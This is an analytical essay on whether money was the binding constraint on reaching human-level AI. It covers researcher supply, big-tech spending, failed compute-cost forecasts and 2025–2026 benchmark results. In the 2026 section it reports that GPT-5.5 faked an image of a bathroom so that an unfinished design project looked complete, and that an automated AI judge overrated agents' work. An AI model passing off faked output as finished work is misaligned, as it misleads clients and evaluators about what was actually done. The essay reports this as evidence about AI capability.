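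The number of AI papers grew faster than any of these counts except the number of self-described specialists. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) counted 5,478 AI papers on the website arXiv in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, an increase of about 45% a year (own arithmetic). Some of the increase may come from more researchers posting their papers there before journals publish them.

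Developers therefore seem able to get more researchers by spending more, but much more slowly than they can get more computers. At 19% to 27% a year, the number of researchers grows 6-fold to 11-fold in a decade. The cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year, which would be more than 6,000-fold over a decade (own arithmetic). A developer who began paying for doctorates in 2015 could have had experienced researchers well before 2025, but one who found the money only in 2023 would mostly have had to hire people other developers had trained.

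### AI systems in place of new staff

A developer might avoid this shortage by having AI systems do some of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* summarises further figures that Anthropic gave in the documents for its planned stock-market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, counting code that Claude wrote. The company also uses Claude to run experiments, prepare training data and automate safety tests.

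The amount of code is a weak measure of research, because longer programs are not necessarily better and an experiment written quickly can still fail. Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors, although the law penalises companies for misleading them in such documents.

Anthropic calculated that, from April 2026, its staff's monthly use of Claude would have cost more at customer prices than the company spent on personnel. That personnel figure excludes pay in shares, which made up nearly two-thirds of total personnel costs in the latest quarter. Customer prices may also be well above what it costs Anthropic to run the model. The comparison therefore shows how heavily staff use Claude, but not how many researchers Claude replaces.

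So far, Claude has not stopped Anthropic from hiring. The company's headcount grew more than fivefold in the same 21 months, which suggests that Claude made additional staff more useful or that the company needed people for work Claude could not do. Anthropic says Claude is part of the reason its revenue grew much faster than its headcount, but much of that revenue growth could come from customers' demand for its models rather than from faster research.

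If AI systems become able to replace researchers, a developer could expand its research by buying more chips, without training anyone or competing for staff. Money would then buy progress toward human-level AI much more directly. But by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research even in February 2026, so a developer trying to finish by the end of 2025 still had to rely on people.

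## Counting the money developers had and would spend

Whether the price of computation, data and staff was an obstacle depends on how much developers could spend and how much they were willing to spend. In 2010 they could have spent thousands of times as much as they were willing to, and most of the change since then has been in their willingness.

### From 2010 to 2025

According to their annual reports, Apple held about $51 billion in cash and securities in the autumn of 2010, Microsoft about $37 billion that summer and Google about $35 billion at the end of the year. Together they had nearly 5,000 times the $25 million that Goertzel wanted for OpenCog (own arithmetic), but he could not raise even $5 million a year. The companies had other plans for their money, and their shareholders would have had a say in how it was spent.

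By 2018 a few rich backers were paying for research aimed at human-level AI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's British accounts show losses of £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, which its parent company covered. DeepMind spent more than it lost, because it also had revenue of about £103 million in 2018 and £266 million in 2019, almost all from other Alphabet companies. OpenAI had far less, with roughly $135 million in donations during its years as a non-profit.

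Alphabet could have paid much more. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put Amazon's 2017 research and development budget at $22.6 billion and Google's at $16.6 billion. DeepMind's 2018 loss was about $600 million, less than 4% of Google's 2017 budget (own arithmetic).

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure, which covers lasting assets such as data centres and chips, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). After their first-quarter results in 2026, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion that year.

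OpenAI and Anthropic are much smaller companies, but AI is their whole business. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and had costs of $34 billion, so investors had to cover a gap of about $21 billion (own arithmetic). OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March of that year, and Anthropic announced a $13 billion round in September. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.6 billion and its operating loss as $8.1 billion, which implies costs of about $12.6 billion (own arithmetic).

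| Date | What the richest companies could draw on | What developers spent on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $123 billion in cash and securities (Apple, Microsoft and Google) | less than the $5 million a year that Goertzel asked for, in his case |
| 2017 to 2018 | $39 billion a year in research budgets (Amazon and Google) | more than $600 million a year (DeepMind's loss) |
| 2025 | $410 billion a year in capital expenditure (four companies) | $19 billion a year (OpenAI's research and development) |

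The middle column mixes savings with yearly budgets, so it shows only roughly how fast resources grew. The last column changed so much that this hardly matters. OpenAI's research budget for 2025 was almost 4,000 times the yearly sum that Goertzel could not raise (own arithmetic). Companies that could have paid for OpenCog many times over in 2010 had become willing to spend billions on AI, mainly because they now expected to make money from it.

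### Sums that are easy to misread

Much of the hardware bought with capital expenditure, the largest of these numbers, is used for purposes other than training AI, including running models for customers, renting computers to other businesses, online shopping and advertising. Even so, the whole figure is often treated as spending on training. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs made up only about 7% of all spending on computation (own arithmetic), counting both research and development and the $1.8 billion that Epoch AI gives for running models.

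Capital expenditure pays for hardware that lasts several years, so it should be compared with the purchase price of a training run's hardware, not with the run's amortised cost. By that measure the four companies had plenty of money, since $410 billion would have bought the $800 million of hardware behind GPT-4 about 500 times (own arithmetic).

Revenue figures can mislead when a company is growing quickly. A run rate takes the revenue of a recent month or quarter and scales it up to a year. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of g a year, then

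run rate at the end of the year = revenue booked in the year × g × ln(g) / (g − 1).

OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.5-fold in 2025, from $3.7 billion to $13 billion, so by the formula its run rate at the end of the year was about 1.75 times its revenue for the year (own arithmetic). Sherwood News (2026) reported an annualised figure of more than $20 billion, which is at least 1.5 times the year's revenue. For a company that grows twelvefold in a year, as Anthropic did in 2025, the formula gives a ratio of 2.7. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Its revenue over the twelve months to the end of June was $19.7 billion (own arithmetic from the figures in Financial Express), so treating the run rate as income would overstate the money Anthropic had received by a factor of more than three.

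Announced sums are an even worse guide to what was spent. OpenAI's founders said in December 2015 that backers had committed $1 billion, about seven times what the non-profit eventually received (own arithmetic). In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, so most of the money could not have bought any computation by the end of 2025.

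Contracts are firmer than announcements, but they also cover future spending. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $518 billion on computation and largely cannot cancel these commitments. Its bill for computation and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. At that rate, the $518 billion would take 29 years to spend (own arithmetic), so the company must expect its spending to rise steeply.

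Reported losses can also overstate how much cash a company spent. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Financial Express attributes $72.4 billion of it to a non-cash charge. Anthropic had issued notes and other instruments that investors can convert into shares, and these became more valuable as the company's valuation rose. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, although no money leaves the company. The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million. The operating loss for 2025 includes the whole $1.5 billion copyright settlement, but only $300 million of it was due before the end of that year.

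### Forecasts built on the 2018 trend

Most forecasts of AI spending made between 2018 and 2022 start from a trend reported in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which tracked the computation behind well-known AI systems from 2012 to 2017. Computation in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year, mainly because researchers paid for more chips and used them at once. OpenAI thought that the biggest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million and that the growth could continue for several more years, though cost would eventually stop it. Carey reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the growth to continue for another five years.

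The growth had already slowed sharply. The 2021 note *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the computation used in large experiments had doubled less than once in almost three years, while OpenAI's curve implied about ten doublings. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 in 2020, just under one doubling (own arithmetic). Growth then picked up again, but not to its earlier rate. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 in July 2025, computation doubled about every eight months. Had the 2018 trend continued, a run in July 2025 would have used about 3 × 10^31 FLOP and cost about $27 trillion at Grok 4's price per FLOP (own arithmetic).

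Carey had asked in July 2018 how long anyone could afford to stay on the curve. His method needs a starting cost, a spending limit and a growth rate:

years until the limit = years per tenfold rise in cost × log10(limit / starting cost).

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including experiments, as a compromise between several clues. DeepMind had trained the system on hardware that cost up to $35 million but also served other projects, and the final run would have cost $35 million at Google's public prices but perhaps a tenth of that internally. The computation used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that their cost rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

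For a private company he set the limit at $20 billion, about the size of the research budgets at Amazon and Google. For the US government he set it at $200 billion, or 1% of national income, because the Manhattan Project had cost about that share at its peak and the Apollo programme about half of it. By the formula, a company would reach its limit in 3.7 to 4.6 years and the government in 4.9 to 6 years. For companies, that means between the spring of 2022 and early 2023. These dates are a few months too late because the calculation treats 0.97 years per tenfold rise as 0.97 tenfold rises per year (own arithmetic).

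Large mistakes about the limits would not have changed the dates much either. Carey calculated that hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would extend the trend by only three to four years. He was right that the trend could not last, but lack of money did not end it. GPT-4, the most expensive known model from the period when he expected companies to run out of money, used about $90 million of computation, including experiments. That is less than a two-hundredth of his private limit (own arithmetic). He had called his figures upper bounds and noted that the trend might stop earlier if AI research proved less useful than people hoped.

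*Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* (Bergal, 2020) made a similar calculation, with computation growing 11.5-fold a year. Starting from a $10 million experiment in 2018, developers could sustain that growth through higher spending alone only until 2022, when a run would cost $200 billion. Bergal concluded that the growth of computation would probably slow, because better chips could not make up the difference. She was less sure that AI progress would also slow, since more efficient methods might compensate.

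### Comparing a training run with national income

Lohn and Musser (2022), of the Georgetown research centre CSET, made the starkest version of the argument in *AI and Compute*. They priced the trend at what Google charged cloud customers for its own chips, and deliberately kept their estimates low by assuming that the chips always ran at full speed. On this basis GPT-3 cost $1.65 million to train, though they thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth. A model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million.

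The projected cost of a single run then passed that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American fusion laboratory, in October 2022, and that of the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023. By October 2024 a run would have cost more than a year of the Apollo programme, and by June 2026 more than the entire output of the United States. Lohn and Musser also calculated that the last date would move to November 2026 if the amount of computation a dollar bought doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two.

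Their Apollo figure of $450 billion assumes the programme took 2.2% of national income a year, about four times the share Carey used. The disagreement barely affects the argument, because at a doubling time of 3.4 months, a fourfold difference in the budget moves the date by about seven months (own arithmetic).

Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They predicted that the trend would break within two or three years if it had not already broken, which it had. In 2024, when a model on the trend line would have cost more than the Apollo program, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

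Lohn and Musser also wrote that the trend had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, even though the 2021 note found that it had ended in that period. The findings differ because of how Lohn and Musser drew the trend line. GPT-3 fell short of their line by a factor of about 5.5. If they had extended the growth from AlphaGo Zero at the same rate, it would have fallen short by a factor of nearly 300 (own arithmetic).

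Their advice to policymakers has held up less well than their prediction. Besides cost, they pointed to the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors. They concluded that progress would rely more on better methods and less on computation, and that governments should emphasize training researchers more. Methods did improve quickly, but developers also kept increasing computation about fivefold a year, a rate that can remain affordable for many years after tenfold annual growth becomes unaffordable.

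### Asking what companies would pay

In her 2020 report on transformative AI, Cotra predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, with $300 million as a more conservative figure. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, sets out her reasons. The figure fitted the 2018 trend and the resources of companies such as Google, and Cotra thought there was enough excitement about AI for several companies to risk a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little at first. She also suspected that the largest secret runs already cost two to eight times as much as the largest published ones.

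For the period after 2025, she considered separately what companies could spend and what they would be willing to spend. The leading companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had a market value about ten times as large. She thought they could probably borrow up to half of their market value. By 2040, one of them might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on building transformative AI. She expected a whole project to cost two to ten times as much as its final training run, which left about $100 billion for the final run. This implies that spending on the largest run doubles roughly every two years from 2025. She capped that spending in the long term at about 1% of the output of the largest economy.

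The most expensive run publicly estimated for 2025 is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at $490 million. Epoch AI got the same result from rental prices as from chip depreciation plus electricity. Cotra's main figure was therefore about twice as high as the estimated cost, and her conservative figure was below it. In August 2022, after technology shares had fallen, she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely than before. Her near-term forecast was less accurate. She thought that someone would probably complete an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-4's run, which finished in August 2022, cost $40 million, and no earlier run is publicly estimated to have cost more. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that she had been "pretty close" on how fast companies would raise their spending.

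A 2022 forecasting tournament produced a much lower number. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier contests, how much computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The median superforecaster answered $35 million. OpenAI had already spent more than that, about $40 million, on GPT-4's final run by the time the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, though it had not yet told the public.

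Many forecasters estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. Those who expected low spending argued that costs had stayed around $10 million for years, that large companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Some expected the growth to end soon because they thought nobody could sustain it. Participants who compared AI with company budgets or past national projects gave higher estimates. The experts in the tournament came about ten times closer to Cotra's estimate than the superforecasters did.

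The longer-range forecasts were further off. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. Starting from $35 million, spending would reach about $300 million in 2050 (own arithmetic), but xAI spent more than that on Grok 4 in 2025.

The table shows each figure beside the nearest known outcome. Carey, Bergal, and Lohn and Musser calculated where the trend would lead if it continued, but they did not expect it to continue, so their figures are projections rather than predictions.

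| Source | Assumption | Cost of the largest run | Nearest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | computation grows tenfold a year for several more years | $27 trillion by July 2025 (own arithmetic) | $490 million |
| Carey, 2018 | $10 million, rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years | $20 billion by 2022 or early 2023 | $90 million, with experiments |
| Bergal, 2020 | $10 million in 2018, rising 11.5-fold a year | $200 billion in 2022 | $40 million |
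| Cotra, 2020 | companies become willing to use more of what they have | $1 billion by 2025 | $490 million |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | $450 million at the end of 2021, doubling every 3.4 months | $450 billion by October 2024 | $130 million to $1.2 billion |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | about $10 million, with a modest increase | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $130 million to $1.2 billion |

Cotra's forecast came closest, though luck may have helped, because she based it partly on the 2018 trend, which had already failed. She also based it on an estimate of how much money companies had and what might persuade them to spend it, and that estimate held up. No known training run came near the limits Carey calculated from company budgets.

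### Whether the money runs out around 2030

In a 2025 debate, Kokotajlo raised the financial objection about a later date, arguing that training costs could not keep rising at the same pace beyond the end of the decade. He had earlier guessed that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI. The largest run of 2020 had cost perhaps $3 million to $5 million, and he estimated that costs had since risen about 300-fold. Another rise of that size would bring the largest run to $500 billion in 2030, which he thought technology companies could not afford. If AI had not transformed the economy by then, he expected progress to taper off, and human-level AI might take much longer.

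His growth rate is about right, but his starting point looks high. An increase of two and a half orders of magnitude from $5 million implies a $1.6 billion training run in 2025, about three times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI's figures imply that GPT-3 cost about $2 million, so the cost rose about 250-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and another rise of that size would bring it to about $120 billion in 2030 (own arithmetic).

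Slower growth would give much lower sums. If costs only double each year, as the data Poleg used suggest, Grok 4's $490 million becomes $16 billion by the middle of 2030. It becomes $39 billion at the 2.4-fold annual rate Cottier and colleagues measured, and about $260 billion at 3.5-fold (own arithmetic). A large technology company could pay $16 billion out of a single year's budget, but $260 billion would take more than a third of what the four largest spenders planned to invest in 2026.

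Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost about ten times what renting it for the final run would have. At the same ratio, a $120 billion run would need $1.2 trillion of hardware and a $500 billion run would need $5 trillion (own arithmetic). Companies would not have to buy it all for one run, since they could use data centres they had built for customers over several years, but they will build those data centres only if customers pay for them.

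This is why replies to Kokotajlo usually start from revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $17.6 billion in 2025. If that sum almost doubled every year, it would reach $500 billion in 2030 (own arithmetic), and both companies have recently grown much faster. A filing shows that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its operating loss fell from 184% of revenue to 4%. Customers were therefore paying for nearly all of its costs, including research.

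A developer can't spend all its revenue on one run. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computation and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If a developer spent the same share, and put 7% of that money into final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, it would need about $13 trillion a year in revenue to pay for a $500 billion run (own arithmetic). That is more than two-fifths of American output. A company could devote a larger share to its biggest run, but it would still need more revenue than any company has ever had.

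Kokotajlo allowed for that outcome, because his prediction applies only if AI has not transformed the economy by 2030. Carey made the same exception in 2018, writing that only enormous economic gains from AI could sustain the trend for more than about a decade. So the two sides disagree less about what companies can afford than about how much useful work AI will do before the money is needed. Fast revenue growth in 2025 and 2026 supports the optimists' view, but it started from a small base, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth could slow.

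Investors could also lose patience before the revenue arrives. A company that depends on them would then have to move staff and chips from research to products that make money quickly. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off in AI and technology shares in October 2026, as investors began to doubt that trillions of dollars of borrowing and building would pay off soon enough. Within about a week, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. By Cotra's rule that a company can borrow up to half its market value, that cut reduced the amount Anthropic could borrow by $250 billion (own arithmetic), although few lenders would apply the rule to a company with Anthropic's revenue.

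Money was still available during the fall. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. The 2022 downturn that made Cotra more cautious did not prevent larger training runs. But those runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which a large company can pay from its profits. Runs that cost hundreds of billions would depend much more on outside investors and lenders.

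The risk differs by developer. Alphabet and Meta earn large profits from advertising and could continue through a fall in the market, perhaps more slowly. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough to cover many years of operating losses at the rate of the preceding six months. The same cash would cover about a quarter of the $518 billion of computation it has agreed to buy (own arithmetic), and the rest has to come from customers or investors.

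## Checking what had been built by the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, the best AI systems could pass for a person in a short conversation and complete many programming tasks that take people hours, but they failed almost all the freelance projects researchers gave them. Human-level AI therefore existed by then only under the weakest of the three definitions.

### Five minutes of conversation

The best evidence on conversation comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). In each round of the experiment, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. A typical round contained only eight messages.

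Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its rounds. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model seemed more human than the real people did. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56%. To check that interrogators were not just guessing, the researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which reached 23%.

Both modern models had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. Without this persona, GPT-4.5's share fell to 36%. Jones and Bergen think this makes little difference, because a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. Their argument is fair when the question is whether a machine passed, but the drop means that personality and style accounted for much of the result.

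Critics of the Turing test have long objected that people are poor judges because they readily see a mind in a simple program. The experiment partly supports this objection. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of rounds and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some took ignorance as a sign of humanity, and the model was playing a character with instructions not to pretend to know much. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how humanlike a system seems, not how intelligent it is. They don't think tricks of style can fully explain the result, since the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same round.

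Better judges or longer conversations might have exposed the model more often. The most accurate interrogators said something strange to see how the witness would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Still, Turing suggested a five-minute conversation, and by that standard a machine had passed by March 2025.

### Hours of programming, few finished projects

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how much work a model can do without help. METR gives models tasks in software and research, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

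In January 2026 METR (2026) put this horizon at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. The original GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, from 170 to 729 minutes, because the suite has few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

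Half is a low success rate for paid work. At 80% reliability the horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That figure comes from METR's previous set of tasks, on which the 50% horizon was 289 minutes, so it should not be compared directly with 320. A logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) through the two older values gives

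chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 289)^0.585),

where t is the time a person would need, in minutes. The model would succeed at about 43% of eight-hour tasks and 22% of tasks that take a 40-hour week (own arithmetic), although the second figure extends the curve well beyond most of METR's tasks. Few employers would keep someone who failed one half-hour task in five.

METR's tasks also cover a narrow range of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole projects, mostly past jobs supplied by freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects included animation, architecture, product design, music and data analysis. They had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with means of 28.9 hours and $633. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept its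 work as at least as good as the professional's.

The best of the six agents, a system called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240 (own arithmetic). Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six, which is 1.2% (own arithmetic) of the $143,991 total. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. In one typical failure, an agent produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at editing audio, designing logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

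Mazeika and colleagues published these results in October, before the last models of the year came out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.2 later scored 2.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 1.25%. The center doesn't list Opus 4.5 separately, but it gives a combined rate of 3.3% for that model and three others whose scores it lists. If all four count equally, Opus 4.5 scored about 3.6% (own arithmetic).

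The curve fitted to METR's figures would predict a success rate of about 38% on a project of median length (own arithmetic), roughly ten times the actual rate. The gap is so large because, outside fields such as programming, the length of a job is a poor predictor of its difficulty for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the freelance projects did not fall as the human working time rose. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

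The freelance test may be somewhat too strict for the middle definition of human-level AI, which requires only the standard of an ordinary worker. The freelancers who supplied projects had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork. But many of the agents' failures, such as empty files, would have been unacceptable from a beginner too. The test was lenient in another way, because it left out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on clients or colleagues. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession.

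### Nearly all work at human cost

A system that fails at more than 95% of remote projects cannot do nearly all human work, so it does not meet the strictest definition, and showing this requires no evidence about robots. The freelance results also show that cheap attempts do not provide cheap labour when most of them fail.

The freelancers' average price was about $22 an hour (own arithmetic), close to the $25 limit that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. In its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety let most models spend up to $50 on a project, much less than the average human price of $633. But a client who can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed also has to pay for the failures. At a success rate of 2.5%, $50 attempts cost $2,000 per acceptable project (own arithmetic), and somebody still has to check every attempt. A client could save money by giving AI only the kinds of work it does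 reliably, but people would still have to do most of the work.

Clients were still hiring human freelancers almost a year after the deadline. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* described a study by OpenAI and Upwork which found that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

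### The milestones of 2009

In March 2009, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence when AI would reach four milestones (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). Most were AI researchers, and people who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic than the rest of the field. The respondents disagreed strongly about both the dates and the order of the milestones (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, *How long until human-level AI?*, 2011).

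| Milestone | At the end of 2025 | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the Turing test | yes for five minutes, unproven for an hour | unchanged |
| Matching a third-grade pupil | yes for the exam, doubtful for a child's general ability | unchanged |
| Nobel-quality science | no | claims of original mathematics, still unsettled |
| Superhuman intelligence | no, except in particular skills | no, except in more skills |

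According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. In an experiment by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025. But the survey's organisers told respondents who asked to assume an hour-long test, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one with tricks, so the experiment cannot settle the forecast.

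By 2025, language models had passed exams much harder than those for third grade, the school year for children of about eight. Mazeika and colleagues note that even tests at the limits of human knowledge were becoming too easy to measure further progress. One of the 2009 respondents had foreseen that better language processing might let a program pass the third-grade exam, and so reach this milestone, without a child's intelligence. A good example is the agents that could write a competent report but delivered an empty file when asked for a video.

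Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. However, they chose the problem and designed the program to solve it, so the Nobel-level work was theirs rather than the program's. destinyland's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, counts seven respondents who expected Nobel-level AI within 20 years, which gives them until 2029. Five of them expected superhuman AI at the same time.

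The respondents also disagreed about whether conversation or science would come first. One thought that prize-winning science would be easier, because a machine in a Turing test has to hide its superior abilities. Conversation came first, but the respondent was right about the need to hide abilities, since GPT-4.5 did best when its instructions limited what it appeared to know.

### Who thought it had arrived in 2025

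Few prominent people claimed in 2025 that human-level AI already existed, but the economist Tyler Cowen did. When OpenAI released o3 in April, he wrote on his blog *Marginal Revolution* that he considered it AGI, and invited doubters to ask it many questions and consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He was judging the model by its answers, and a system can answer questions very well without being able to carry out a long job. METR later estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about two hours.

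Others thought human-level AI was near. Legg gave even odds of it by 2028, and Musk had predicted it for 2025. But Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, because agents could not retain what people taught them and were still poor at using computers.

Mazeika and colleagues fall between these positions. They wrote that current systems have general cognitive skills and already cover a substantial part of human ability, but are far from able to do remote work on their own. They traced many failures to agents that could not check their own work, especially when that required looking closely at a building design or playing a game. Someone reading a model's answer can check it in seconds and ask again, but an agent working alone has to notice its own mistakes. This explains how Cowen could be so impressed by the same generation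 of models that failed nearly every freelance project.

### How far 2026 changed the picture

By the middle of 2026, the best result on the freelance projects had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety had also given the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise the work before delivery. Some of the increase may come from these better conditions, which would mean that the 2025 results understated what the older models could do. Even so, the center judged that none of the three Fable 5 projects it published as examples would have satisfied a client.

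The center also found that automatic scoring exaggerated the progress. An AI judge it had built and calibrated on older models accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed.

GPT-6 Astra had the most striking scores. OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and claimed the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. It also reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced those puzzles in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, so the models of 2025 would presumably have failed almost completely.

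Astra's score on the puzzles depends on the software around it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models. The 99.9% result used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps available as it works. Developers sell models together with such software, so the higher score fairly measures what the whole system can do, but the lower one is better for comparing Astra with its competitors. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

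The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* ran the headline "AGI has arrived" in September, but the article also reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this. Tests of professional work partly support him. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long tasks from 55 branches of industry, Astra passed 42.6%, and the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%. These rates are far above those on the freelance projects, but the exam includes only tasks whose results can be verified, which leaves out much of the judgement that clients pay for. Epoch AI's trial of newer models on its own researchers' work also partly supports Marcus.

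Many forecasters still expect a long wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. They answered in April and May, before Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI released Astra. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

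The panel's definition explains part of the gap between its forecast and Legg's forecast of 2028. It requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could do accounting, programming and architecture as well as the average professional in each field and still not qualify.

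## Testing whether money was what was missing

No one had built human-level AI by the end of 2025, but that does not show what held developers back. If money was the binding constraint, more money would have led to human-level AI sooner, while more ideas, staff or time would have helped little without more money. The evidence comes from what specialists expected extra money to achieve, how large state projects turned out, what a modern model would have cost on older hardware, and what has driven AI progress since 2012.

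### What specialists expected money to do

In the 2009 survey of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, Goertzel and colleagues asked respondents twice when each milestone would be reached, once with funding as it was and once with an extra $100 billion a year for research. According to AI Impacts, the extra money changed the predictions by only a few years.

Some copies of the questionnaire said $1 billion by mistake, so respondents were not all judging the same sum. Even the smaller sum was 40 times what Goertzel wanted for five years of work on OpenCog (own arithmetic).

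Most respondents doubted that a massive increase in funding would have a big payoff, and several thought it would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to raising and administering money. One expected it to bring corruption and make dissent harder. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and one wrote that AGI "requires more theoretical study than real investment". Another argued that building AGI would require tools that researchers first had to develop from earlier ones, and that even a crash programme would have to wait for those tools to mature.

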